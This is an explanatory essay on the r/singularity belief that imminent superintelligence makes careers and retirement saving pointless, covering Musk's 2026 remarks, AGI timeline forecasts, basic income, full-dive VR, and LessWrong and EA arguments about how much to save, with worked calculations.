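# "Just wait for ASI": the r/singularity view that planning a career and saving money are pointless

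## The case for waiting, from r/singularity to Elon Musk

"Just wait for ASI" sums up the attitude of some members of r/singularity, a large Reddit forum. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People who fully hold this view expect ASI so soon that they see no point in building a career, saving for retirement or looking after their long-term health. They think ASI will provide what those efforts were meant to secure. In January 2026 Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, gave similar advice about savings and education on a podcast.

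The forum takes its name from the technological singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what life will be like afterwards. Its description of the subject cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the singularity for around 2045, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word and predicted it before 2030. One milestone on the way is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The forum's stated purpose is to study the coming of greater-than-human intelligence, in the belief that people should act deliberately so that it benefits humanity.

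In the spring of 2024 the forum had about 2.3 million subscribers. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities, lists about 4.0 million for late 2026. It shows 42,000 new members in 2021, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024 and 342,000 in 2025, so about 85% of the members joined in the two calendar years after ChatGPT came out. Because subscribing takes only one click, these figures measure little more than interest in AI. No survey measures how many subscribers, or how many people anywhere, have given up planning because of AI.

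### The argument in four steps

On the forum the view turns up mostly in fragments, a hope here and a joke there. As an argument it has four steps:

1. ASI will arrive within years, long before most careers and pensions pay off.
2. It will make goods so cheap that scarcity ends, or it will create enough wealth for governments to fund a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement.
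3. The things people work and save for today (comfort, status, experiences, health) will then be free or nearly so. Cheap goods take care of comfort, full-dive virtual reality of experiences, and medicine of health.
4. Effort that people spend now on the distant future will therefore buy them nothing they would not have had anyway.

Full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) is a hypothetical technology that feeds all the senses directly through the brain. The blogger vatsadev, in *Thoughts on FDVR*, noticed that searches for the abbreviation always end up at r/singularity. Much of the argument for waiting depends on FDVR, because it would let people with no money have the experiences of the rich. In a thread from about January 2023, the user CogGear imagined most people plugging into perfect worlds and leaving "their boring realities" behind, which CogGear found scary. Another user, AvgAIbot, was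 sure it would happen, especially if the gap between rich and poor kept growing. AvgAIbot wrote that "When you're poor, you can't travel the world", but that virtual reality would provide the adventures instead once it was good and cheap enough. Someone else in the thread looked forward to AI-made pills for practically every major problem.

Status doesn't fit easily on the list, because part of what people want from a good job or a good address is to have more than others, and no amount of production can give that to everybody at once. A sceptic on the forum wrote in early 2023 that after the singularity people will still "want what someone else has".

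Other posts from the same months are sadder. One member wrote that the hope of AGI "easily represents 70% of the interest in living my life", and that travelling, studying and exercising did not appeal in the same way. Another kept checking their phone at two in the morning in case the world had changed so much that there would be no work the next day. Several people replied with advice to talk to someone, get fit or find an interest. Critics on the forum call this kind of hope "hopium", internet slang for comforting hope that goes beyond the evidence.

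These members describe a mood, and none reports having stopped paying into a pension or dropped out of a degree. Those who ask whether planning still makes sense have not made up their minds. The clearest case of a member acting on the view is a small one from the spring of 2024, when someone admitted to taking far too many photographs and buying more hard drives instead of deleting any, in the belief that AGI would one day organize them. This member risked little, because if AGI never does so, they will only have bought some extra hard drives.

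### Work, money and health

The case against planning a career, unlike the case against saving, doesn't depend on abundance. If AI does a doctor's work better by the time a student finishes ten years of medical training, much of the time and money spent on it is wasted, whether or not scarcity is over. But the student then has no job and, without cheap goods or a basic income, nothing to live on except savings, so the same forecast is a reason to save. Saving is pointless only if abundance follows the loss of work and reaches the saver in time.

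Somebody who puts off treatment because they expect better medicine later is betting that doctors will learn to repair the damage before it kills them. But the better someone expects medicine to become, the more reason they have to stay alive and healthy until then, and the people most hopeful about life extension tend to draw that conclusion. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Moonshots*, expects technology to slow or reverse ageing within the next decade. In the conversation with Musk that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Diamandis said that meanwhile "the important thing is not to die from something stupid".

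The argument against saving is strongest when it requires only that a dollar buy more happiness now than it will after abundance, not that money become worthless. Economists often assume that the happiness from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends, so that the dollar means ten times as much to someone living on $40,000 a year as to someone living on $400,000. A 30-year-old who lives on $40,000 and saves one dollar at 5% a year above inflation will have $4.32 at 60. If everyone is ten times richer by then, the $4.32 will bring only as much happiness as 43 cents would have brought at 30, so the saver would have been better off spending the dollar at 30.

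Without abundance, saving is the better choice. If the same person still lives on $40,000 at 60, the saved dollar does more than four times as much good then as it would have done at 30. On these figures, spending it at 30 is better only for someone more than about 85% sure of the tenfold abundance. If abundance would instead make money worthless, the threshold falls to 77%. A higher return on the savings would raise both thresholds. So even in its best form, the argument requires a good deal of confidence both that ASI will arrive and that the wealth will reach the saver.

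One commenter questioned that confidence under *Rational retirement plans*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The commenter pointed out that nobody has built a superintelligence, and that natural limits might keep one only far enough above human intelligence that people could still control it. The commenter therefore still saw "some reason for retirement funds".

### Musk's version

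Musk talked to Diamandis and the co-host Dave Blundin for about three hours in the episode of *Moonshots* dated 6 January 2026. Diamandis had been pressing him on an old question about full automation: who will have the money to buy what companies make if they no longer pay wages? He asked whether the government would tax the profits and hand them out. Musk answered with a "side recommendation" not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement". His next sentence in The Singju Post's transcript is "In like 10 or 20 years it won't matter."

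Most of the press ran Musk's two sentences together. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying "retirement in 10 or 20 years", which sounds like advice to people in their fifties. The transcript's punctuation makes the remark a forecast of when savings will stop mattering to anyone.

Diamandis interjected that perhaps "we're not going to be here" by then. (Some people do skip saving because they expect AI to wipe out humanity, but that is a different argument.) Musk then said nobody will need a pension pot "if any of the things that we've said are true". "Any" is far too weak a condition. One of the things Musk had said was that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs. If only that were true, an office worker who lost a job at 50 would need savings more than ever. Musk's conclusion also requires the claims about income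 to be true, and he was least sure of those.

That income is called "universal high income", and it goes further than UBI in that "everyone can have whatever they want". Asked how it would work, Musk admitted "it's not like I got this all figured out". His best guess was that prices would fall, because robots and AI would increase the output of goods and services faster than governments increase the supply of money. Falling prices don't help a person who has no money, so someone still has to send that person a payment. Later in the conversation Musk more or less accepted this, and hoped the government could "just issue people free money", as it did with the pandemic cheques.

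Musk also warned that "the transition will be bumpy", with "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity simultaneously". Diamandis worried most about the next three to seven years. Those are the years when a person would want savings, so the warning seems at odds with the advice not to save.

Musk said he could not see why anybody would be in college now except for the social life. When Diamandis suggested that people should not go to medical school, Musk agreed that it was "pointless." He expected Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to outdo the best human surgeons within three years, or four to be safe, and everyone to have better medical care than the American president gets today. He was not advising people to neglect their health, and in the same conversation he mentioned a recent MRI scan and said he no longer ate doughnuts for breakfast.

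Musk returned to the theme in June 2026, as the stock-market launch of his rocket company SpaceX made him the first trillionaire. *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he told Diamandis, "I think money will stop being relevant at some point in the future." His reason was again that output would outgrow the money supply. This time he gave no date for money becoming irrelevant, though in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, a machine transcript, he also predicts that the economy will be more than ten times its present size in ten years. That is the tenfold abundance used in the calculation above, and it would still leave a saved dollar worth something.

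### The reaction

The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* summed up the usual guidance as save early, save consistently and leave no money on the table. (A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account with tax advantages, to which employers often contribute.) A columnist for Prime Financial refused to throw out a retirement plan on the word of a man whose fortune could last hundreds of generations, and reported that financial advisers largely agreed. Musk's wealth does not make his forecast wrong, but it means he loses nothing if it is, while a listener who follows his advice could lose a great deal.

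Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* made the practical objection most plainly. If Musk is right, people who saved will still have everything they need, including the luxuries they went without, but if he is wrong, people who did not save are in trouble. Gizmodo saw "really no harm" in saving except having less to spend now. This slightly understates the harm, because a holiday skipped at 30 is a real loss and some savers will not live to enjoy the abundance. But having no savings if Musk is wrong is a much larger loss, and his record with dates gives no reason to ignore it. In 2024 he predicted AGI for 2025, and by the time of the podcast he had moved the date to 2026.

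Some critics disagreed with Musk for reasons other than doubts about AI. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column, Schrager (2026) says she expects AI to make Americans richer and healthier, and has money in an index fund for that reason. But she argues that AI cannot suspend "the basic laws of economics". Ioana Marinescu, an economist who studies basic income at the University of Pennsylvania, has a more political worry, which Musk's account of falling prices does not address. Rogelberg quotes her fear that those who gain from AI will ask afterwards "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

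The advice would also make little difference to many Americans, because they already save little. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of adults had set aside three months of expenses for an emergency, down from 59% in 2021, and fewer than half could have paid a $2,000 bill from savings. Households without such savings would be among the first to suffer in a bumpy transition.

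## The "hopium" criticism and the evidence on its three targets

People who call a post hopium usually accuse the poster of disliking their job or their life, wanting something to end that situation, and turning the wish into a forecast. In an early-2023 thread on r/singularity about hope, one commenter wrote, "You're avoiding the failures of your own life". A gentler commenter told the original poster that this was despair and not hope. Another wrote, "The rapture of the nerds." The original poster didn't really disagree, saying they had lost faith in their own life and hoped technology would be "the thing that'll finally fix me".

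None of this makes the forecast false, because wanting something to happen does not make it less likely. Not everyone who expects the singularity wants it, either. One person in the same thread expected it to be overwhelmingly negative, both for them and for the world. Another claimed to be going by the numbers "despite how I feel about it".

Wishful thinking makes the forum's agreement poor evidence, because people who want the same thing tend to find the same arguments convincing. It also probably distorts beliefs about what follows ASI more than beliefs about when it will arrive. Superintelligence in 2030 could bring mass unemployment, human extinction or plenty for all. Someone who moves from "it will come soon" to "it will come soon and look after me" has picked the nicest of several possibilities. That choice rests on claims about timing, distribution and virtual reality, which evidence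 can test regardless of what the people making them hope for.

### Timing

Forecasters who seem to be decades apart are often predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, an account of an earlier interview, defines the term. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast on which the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their expectations. Much later dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events.

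| Who | What they are predicting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | An intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, in The Decoder | Full AGI: the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
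| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |

Legg's 65% is therefore a forecast of minimal AGI, not ASI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, and superintelligence comes after full AGI on Legg's scale. The institute's panel was forecasting a much harder milestone, which isn't reached if the best people in even one profession still outperform the machines. Erdil gives a one-in-five chance that AI will outdo every expert within about two years, but he doesn't expect full automation, which presumably includes physical work, until around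 2040.

Optimists can reply that cautious forecasters have lately erred in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and Todd had been too slow as well. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only a little: what they expected in six months took between six and 18. If the same correction applies to Legg, whose deadline was 13 months away when he gave the 65%, minimal AGI would arrive by early 2030 at the latest. (That is only a rough guide, because Legg gave a probability and not a promise.)

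Todd's result is a good reason to think 2047 is too late. It doesn't show by how much, since a forecaster can underrate next year's models and still be right that the last few professions will take decades. In 2023 a sceptic on the forum was frustrated that members would not accept that GPT was no sign of "the imminent singularity and the end of their difficulties". Todd's result makes the sceptic's doubt about an imminent singularity look much weaker, but whether members' difficulties will end is a separate question, and faster progress in models has not settled it.

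Even if the forum is right and minimal AGI arrives in 2027, its arrival alone won't cover anyone's living costs. Companies have to put it to work, and output has to rise, including the output of things like housing that also need land and building permits. Then either prices must fall a very long way or a government must tax the gains and distribute them under rules that cover the person in question. People can lose their jobs at the first of these stages and not receive an income until the last. An illustrator who loses her clients in 2028 and qualifies for a basic income in 2036 needs another way to support herself for eight years.

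Even people with short timelines can think the first stage will be slow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stands by a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and suppose that it can do all white-collar work. Patel argues that current models are less productive than people because they lack some of people's basic ability to learn. Members of r/singularity have also become harder to impress. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter's account of a month on the forum in 2026, quotes a commenter who had seen enough robot acrobatics and wanted to see a robot "doing laundry and folding clothes". Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

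How much the delay matters depends on what someone is planning. A 30-year-old saving for age 60 needs abundance by about 2056, so even full automation in 2040 could be early enough. But someone who sees a 90% chance that ASI creates tenfold abundance by 2056, and a 90% chance that it then reaches them, has only an 81% chance of benefiting. Justifying spending the money now takes about 85%, though 81% would be just enough if abundance made money worthless. The median expert gives roughly even odds by 2050, and only on the assumption that the milestone comes this century at all. Someone who shares that view falls far short, even before considering whether the abundance would reach them.

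### Who gets the abundance

Abundance does not determine who owns the goods. A 2026 r/singularity thread about basic income and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, turned into a dispute over ownership. The Lurk Report found the usual distrust of AI executives there, but also a commenter who argued that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything". The commenter wanted broad collective ownership of the world's businesses to prevent a catastrophic concentration of power. In the same month, members were joking that the AI company Anthropic would account for 100% of the world economy in 21 months.

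The commenter's worry is about power, and it would remain even if the payments were generous. Since the industrial revolution, governments have had selfish reasons to look after the people they govern. Educated, healthy people made a country richer and its army stronger, and they could strike or refuse orders if treated badly enough. Once machines do the work and the fighting, a government that neglects its people loses neither output nor security. A basic income would then depend only on law and goodwill. A later government could halve it for people whose politics it disliked, and they could not strike in protest.

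Retired people are a partial counterexample. They can't strike either, yet rich democracies pay them pensions, largely because they vote. If elections survive, people without jobs could also vote themselves an income, and they would far outnumber today's pensioners. But pensioners have allies who still work, including children who would otherwise have to support them, and workers expect to be old one day. Voting also doesn't help people who live under governments they can't remove, or in countries with no large AI companies to tax. Kenyans, for example, can't vote on what the US government does with the profits of American firms. The loss of bargaining power therefore doesn't rule out a basic income, but it is a reason to doubt that one would be universal or safe from cuts.

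No national government appears to have committed itself to a basic income funded by AI. So far the idea is mostly being discussed in institutes and essays, some of them from the AI companies themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that one of the new body's topics will be how to give everyone a stake in growth driven by AI. Governments could move faster than this suggests. In the pandemic they improvised large payments within weeks once the emergency was plain. They may do so again, but anyone who relies on that is counting on a law that has not been written yet.

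The optimists' best reply is that enough economic growth would make it easy to support everyone. The United States now produces roughly $90,000 a year per person, so paying every resident $40,000 a year would take about 44% of output. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take 4.4%, and if it grew a hundredfold, less than half of one percent. Federal taxes already take about 17% of output. A country that rich could abolish poverty without being especially generous, and even voters who opposed the payment would hardly notice its cost.

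Such a payment would be harder to fund for the whole world. Global output is about $14,000 per person, so even after tenfold growth, paying everyone $40,000 would take some 29% of it, and much of that money would have to cross borders. Private giving could fill the gap only if growth were extraordinary. American billionaires' wealth would have to double about 16 times before 1% of it could provide $500,000 for each person on Earth. At the ordinary pace of one doubling every 20 years or so, that would take more than three centuries. If their wealth grew tenfold every ten years, the pace Musk has predicted for the economy, it would take about 48 years, and today's 30-year-old would be 78.

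So a small share is enough if growth is enormous and somebody is willing to hand the share over. Growth can make giving up that share almost painless, but it can't make anyone willing to do it, and people who have lost their bargaining power have fewer ways to insist on it.

### Full-dive virtual reality

The hope that FDVR will make up for having no money depends on a brain-computer interface, a device that exchanges signals directly with the brain. The r/singularity user 3ntrope (2024) argued in January of that year that such a device could easily be 50 to 100 years away, mainly because developers would have to test implants on people, not because of limits in computing. Most countries would consider it unethical to operate on a healthy person's brain, so the technology can advance only as fast as researchers can find patients with a medical need for implants.

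In *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)*, a contributor to the FutureTimeline forum came to a similar view because the device must supply all five senses and respond in real time to thoughts, memories and emotions. The contributor guessed that laboratories might be trying this on mice or primates by 2040 to 2050, with human use some time later.

Believers answer that these dates assume human researchers. PulseAugur's *AI Acceleration Fuels Speculation on Immersive Virtual Reality Timelines* lists a thread in which the user ThatIsNotIllegal asks when full immersion will come given "the current acceleration of AI". The question seems to assume that the date depends on the speed of AI, which may be true for part of the work. An ASI could design better electrodes, work out how the brain encodes a smell, and build the virtual worlds. But it could not shorten the wait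 to see what an implant does to a person over ten years.

Suppose that FDVR is 50 years away, with 25 years of research followed by 25 years of human trials. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall to 27.5 years, but even instant research would leave the 25 years of trials. The trials would also have to be large. If 3,000 people receive an implant and none of them suffers a particular serious injury, researchers can be about 95% confident that the risk of that injury is below one in 1,000. A paralysed patient might accept a risk near that limit, but it is high for an entertainment product with a billion users.

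FDVR could arrive within a few years of ASI only if the ASI made most of the trials unnecessary, either by predicting side effects well enough for regulators to trust the predictions or by finding a method that requires no surgery. Something far more capable than the best human scientists might be able to do either. But both are guesses about what an ASI could do, and the first also requires regulators to agree.

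The brain-computer interfaces of 2026 are far from providing full-dive virtual reality (FDVR). Those in human trials are mainly for people with paralysis or other serious conditions, and they mostly read signals from the brain to let someone move a cursor or produce speech. FDVR depends much more on sending signals into the brain. The best precedent is the cochlear implant, which has sent sound signals to the hearing nerve for decades, but it restores only one sense, at lower quality than natural hearing.

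3ntrope was more optimistic about virtual reality in general. The post's argument was that a headset as sharp and wide as human vision, gloves that push back against the fingers and a treadmill that works in every direction would together be nearly as good, and that people alive now could see them. For flying and racing games, a good headset on a moving rig already comes close. This equipment costs money, so anyone who hopes to spend the 2030s in the best virtual worlds available has a reason to save.

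### "We'll just hang out"

Fernando Borretti, a programmer, accepts nearly all of the optimists' claims but still dislikes the future they describe. The standard answer to what people will do after the singularity is that they will just hang out. In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"*, Borretti (2026) points out that hanging out requires other people, their desire to see you, and your desire to see them, and argues that a permanent holiday would undermine all three.

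People mostly meet through work, study and needing one another's help. As a teenager, Borretti had trouble installing Linux, asked strangers in chatrooms for help, and made friends with some of them. Today he would ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He still has the friends he made before AI, but a younger person can't make friends that way. If everyone receives the same basic income "whether you're illiterate or a PhD", few people will go to university, and cities will lose much of their purpose. AI-made entertainment keeps getting better and cheaper, so staying in becomes more attractive each year. Those who do go out may find one another dull, because they have never struggled at anything or learned to do it well. Longer lives would make this worse, because old friends would drift away or die in accidents and nobody would replace them.

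The best answer is that people already do many things together that have no economic point. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still join chess clubs, study openings for years and make friends over the board. Amateur choirs keep singing even though recordings sound better. Many people who lose their workplace when they retire fill the time with gardens, grandchildren and committees. Even Borretti's chatroom was a hobby. People were drawn to it partly because their help was useful, which AI does take away, but people enjoy playing chess together without being useful in that sense. In the hopeful thread of 2023, one member who collected insects recommended buying a decent microscope and was sure that the hobby would "still be interesting afterward".

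This answers Borretti better for adults who already have skills and friends than for children who may grow up with perfect entertainment and no need to learn anything. People in chess clubs today learned at school and work to concentrate and to put up with one another, and nobody knows how many would join without that training. If Borretti is even partly right, waiting is a bad way to prepare for the world the forum hopes for, because someone who gives up study and work at 22 also gives up the places where people now make the friends and learn the skills that, on Borretti's account, will be hardest to come by later.

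## Saving money when AI may come soon: the LessWrong and EA arguments

Musk argues against saving because he expects AI to make everyone rich. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many people who expect powerful AI soon think it could also kill everyone. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.) Savings would be useless whether AI made everyone rich or killed everyone, so a person can be unsure which will happen and still doubt that saving is worthwhile. These debates are usually about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Participants' advice ranges from saving nothing to saving more than usual.

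### Saving nothing

*Rational retirement plans* (about 2023) tells people in their 20s to 40s to plan only for the next 20 years, because superintelligence is likely to arrive by then. It argues that if superintelligence is a disaster, saving will have been a waste, and that if it goes well, $1 a month might buy everything a person needs and the value of a dollar will "collapse".

Like Musk's argument about falling prices, this one assumes that everyone will have at least a little money. If everything a person needs costs $1 a month, someone with $1,000 can live on it for 83 years, but someone with no money still can't buy any of it.

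Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He still has the 401(k) he opened as an engineer at Google, but Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he has not paid into it for about ten years. Asked whether he thought there was a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares said it looked to him like "More than 50% that we don't have a decade".

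Musk and Soares give the same advice about pensions for opposite reasons. Musk tells people not to worry, while Soares expects extinction and says he does everything he can to prevent it. Soares's reason doesn't depend on any government sharing out the wealth, but it does depend on his being right about extinction, and his estimate of "more than 50%" could leave a large chance that he will still be alive in ten years.

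In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) advises people to save most of what they normally would, even though he considers it very likely that AGI would wipe out everything of value if it came reasonably soon. People sometimes ask why those who expect doom don't borrow as much as they can and spend it. Mowshowitz answers that someone who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay the loan if the world is still there has to prepare for repayment now, and so gains little. He also thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or a month but soon feels empty.

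### Saving in proportion to the odds

Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes that people multiply what they would otherwise have saved by their estimate of the probability that TAI will *not* have come by the time they retire. A person who puts it at 30% would save 30% of the normal amount. Denkenberger would give much of the difference to charity instead of spending it on a bucket list, since the items on the list will be cheaper after TAI if things go well. The rule has exceptions for people with generous employer contributions and for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon.

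A made-up example, not Denkenberger's, tests the rule. Someone earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years in retirement, with no investment returns and no state pension. Savings are worthless if TAI comes by retirement, and there is a 30% chance that it doesn't. Without any prospect of TAI, this person would save a third of their income and live on $40,000 a year throughout.

When TAI is a possibility, the best plan depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It measures how fast an extra dollar gains value as a person gets poorer. The earlier calculations about tenfold abundance assumed a γ of 1, which means that halving someone's spending doubles the value of an extra dollar to them. With a γ of 2, the value quadruples.

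Saving another dollar is worthwhile as long as its value in retirement, multiplied by the 30% chance of needing it, exceeds its value now. Under the best plan, the two are equal, and spending in retirement divided by spending while working is p^(1/γ), where p is the 30% chance. That ratio is 0.30 if γ is 1 and 0.55 if γ is 2.

| Plan | Share of income saved | Yearly spending while working | Yearly spending in retirement, if TAI has not come |
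|---|---|---|---|
| Normal saving, ignoring TAI | 33% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Denkenberger's rule | 10% | $54,000 | $12,000 |
| Best plan if γ = 1 | 13% | $52,200 | $15,700 |
| Best plan if γ = 2 | 21.5% | $47,100 | $25,800 |

Someone who follows the rule saves too little here because it doesn't account for how poor they will be if TAI doesn't come. They live on $54,000 while working and $12,000 in retirement. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth 4.5 times as much to them in retirement as it was while they were working. After multiplying by the 30% chance, it is still worth 1.35 times as much, so they should have saved more. If γ is 2, it is worth about six times as much after the same multiplication. Denkenberger also wrote that initial calculations pointed to saving somewhat more than the rule says.

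A state pension makes the rule look better. If the same person can count on $20,000 a year from the government, normal saving falls to about $13,300 a year and the rule gives $4,000. The best plan is then to save nothing if γ is 1 and about $5,000 a year if γ is 2, so the rule is a reasonable compromise for someone with a decent state pension but risky for someone without one.

By the same calculation, someone closer to Soares's view who is 95% sure that savings will be useless should still save about $1,500 a year if γ is 1, and about $6,000 if γ is 2, assuming no state pension. With the $20,000 pension, they should save nothing in either case. So saving nothing can be rational, but only for someone who is nearly certain that savings will be useless and has another source of income in old age.

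### Saving as usual, in accounts that allow early withdrawal

Some people who expect the world to change greatly save money but avoid retirement accounts because they want to be able to spend it soon. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Kaufman (2024) thinks this is often a mistake, at least in the United States. His main example is the Roth 401(k). Workers pay into it from taxed income, and the growth is tax-free if they wait until 59½ to withdraw it.

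Retirement savings are easier to reach than most people suppose. After leaving an employer, a worker can usually move the money to an individual retirement account and withdraw what they paid in without tax or penalty. The money is also safer than it would be in an ordinary account. Bankruptcy courts generally leave about the first $1.5 million alone, and people who win a lawsuit against the saver can't take what is in a 401(k). Means tests for public benefits usually exclude it too, which could matter a lot if AI put someone out of work and the government first responded with a payment only for people with few assets.

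Withdrawing the growth early is harder than Kaufman's post suggested. He wrote that savers could take gains out tax-free before 59½ through a scheme of equal yearly payments, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out that they would still owe income tax on the gains. The payments are also spread over the saver's expected lifetime, so they are little use to someone who thinks there are ten years left. For a person in the top tax bracket, tax and penalty together would take about 47% of the gains, against about 24% in an ordinary account. The loss is much smaller for a middle-income earner. In an example Kaufman worked out in reply, a saver who needed most of a $198,000 balance early ended up about $9,000 worse off for having used the Roth account.

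An employer's contribution can easily outweigh that. Pandori, a member of the EA Forum, has pledged to donate money instead of adding to savings until 2030, but still fills a 401(k), partly because the employer adds 50 cents to every dollar. The penalty for withdrawing the resulting $1.50 early is 15 cents, which leaves the worker 35% ahead before income tax, provided the employer's share is theirs to keep and the plan allows the withdrawal.

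Kaufman has since changed his plans. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reports that he and his wife gave away 81% of their 2025 income, and concludes that they should stop paying into their retirement accounts so they can donate more. He sees roughly three possible futures. AI could go very badly, it could make the world so rich that they won't need the money, or it could turn out to be no big deal. Their savings would give them a better life only in the third, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely.

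This is much less risky than it sounds. The family could pay off their house and still have about $1 million. That money and the $4,800 a month they get from renting out part of the house would bring in about $100,000 a year before tax. Few of his readers will have that much to fall back on, and one commenter with far smaller savings said the post made them slightly anxious.

The three futures also leave out a world that is weird but neither deadly nor clearly good. In the same post, Kaufman gives a 35% chance that we will be in such a world by 2028, and savings might be very useful in it. He does consider a future that is bad but not fatal, and calls it the largest risk to his plan, but he has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would make much difference. He is probably right about his own family, since he already has $1 million saved.

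### Saving more

Suppose AI makes the world much richer, property rights survive, wages disappear and governments redistribute little. Savings would then matter more than they do today, because people could no longer earn their way out of trouble. People in Silicon Valley who fear this outcome talk of a "permanent underclass" of people who would own no capital when AI made their labour worthless, and who could never catch up.

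An early end to wages could by itself justify saving more than usual. The normal saver in the example above, who starts work at 25, would have $400,000 by 45. If wages ended then, that money would have to last 40 years instead of 20, and without investment returns it would provide only $10,000 a year.

Explosive economic growth could make savings last much longer. One estimate on the EA Forum is that someone who spends $1,000 a month would need only about $71,000 to live on indefinitely. It assumes that they lose their job just as growth starts to speed up, get no help from governments or AI companies, and earn a return equal to the growth of the world economy. The $71,000 figure is for a scenario in which growth accelerates steadily over 20 years, from the economy doubling every 20 years to doubling every year. In the same scenario, living on $40,000 a year would take about $236,000.

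Nearly all the risk of running out of money is in the early years. If growth never accelerated, the $71,000 would last less than seven years. It would also run out early if the saver owned the wrong shares, or if rents rose as fast as the economy, which could happen because AI can't make more land.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the fear of a permanent underclass is a poor reason to accumulate wealth. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he says the fear is mostly found among well-off people in Silicon Valley. He sees only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between annihilation and plenty for all. Even in those cases he expects people to be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, and someone who owned whole galaxies could give everybody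 a moon.

This is a persuasive argument against spending the next few years trying to get very rich. It is less reassuring for someone with $5,000 in the bank, who could lose a job long before AI creates such vast wealth. It also relies on the rich being generous to people who can't make them pay.

*On Owning Galaxies* gives another argument against the idea. Its author doubts that property rights will survive the singularity at all, and blames "a huge lack of imagination for the future" for the belief that people will trade OpenAI shares for galaxies. If property rights don't survive, saving for the singularity is as pointless as Soares thinks, though saving for the years before it is not. But nobody knows whether they will survive, and even a modest chance that savings keep their value is some reason to save. In the example with no state pension and a γ of 1, raising the chance that savings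 are useful from 30% to 40% raises the best saving rate from 13% to 17%.

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, users debated whether to take a family trip to Italy now or invest the money. The original poster favoured the trip, since by 2040 his readers may be either much richer or dead. He thought people in their 30s or younger would usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050, though he also recommended an emergency fund. A commenter replied that $1,000 might grow to $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy, and that owning shares at the right moment might determine who gets what for millions of years.

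The author answered that this would require a specific degree of power concentration, in which billions of people were permanently shut out but the very richest still couldn't dispossess someone who had skipped a trip to Italy and invested the $7,500 in Nvidia, the chip company. He doubted that having $107,500 invested instead of $100,000 would make any measurable difference.

The arithmetic mostly supports taking the trip for somebody who already has savings. If shares rise a thousandfold, the $100,000 becomes $100 million, and investing the $7,500 instead of going to Italy would add $7.5 million, which a person that rich would barely notice. For someone with no investments, investing that $7,500 would mean having $7.5 million instead of nothing. So the chance of enormous returns is a good reason to own some shares, but a weak reason to go without things to buy more.

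### If the forecast is wrong

Someone who saves $500 a month from age 25 to 65, earning 5% a year above inflation, compounded monthly, would retire with about $763,000 in today's money. If they expected transformative AI soon and saved nothing until 35, then saved $500 a month, they would retire with about $347,000 (45%) less. In exchange, they would have had an extra $60,000 to spend between 25 and 35.

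People who stop saving can still start again and make up the difference, and the next five to ten years should show whether the short AI timelines were right. Catching up from age 35 would take about $917 a month instead of $500, which someone whose career has gone well can probably afford. But by then AI could also have pushed down their wages without making anything else much cheaper, leaving them with neither the savings nor the income to replace them.

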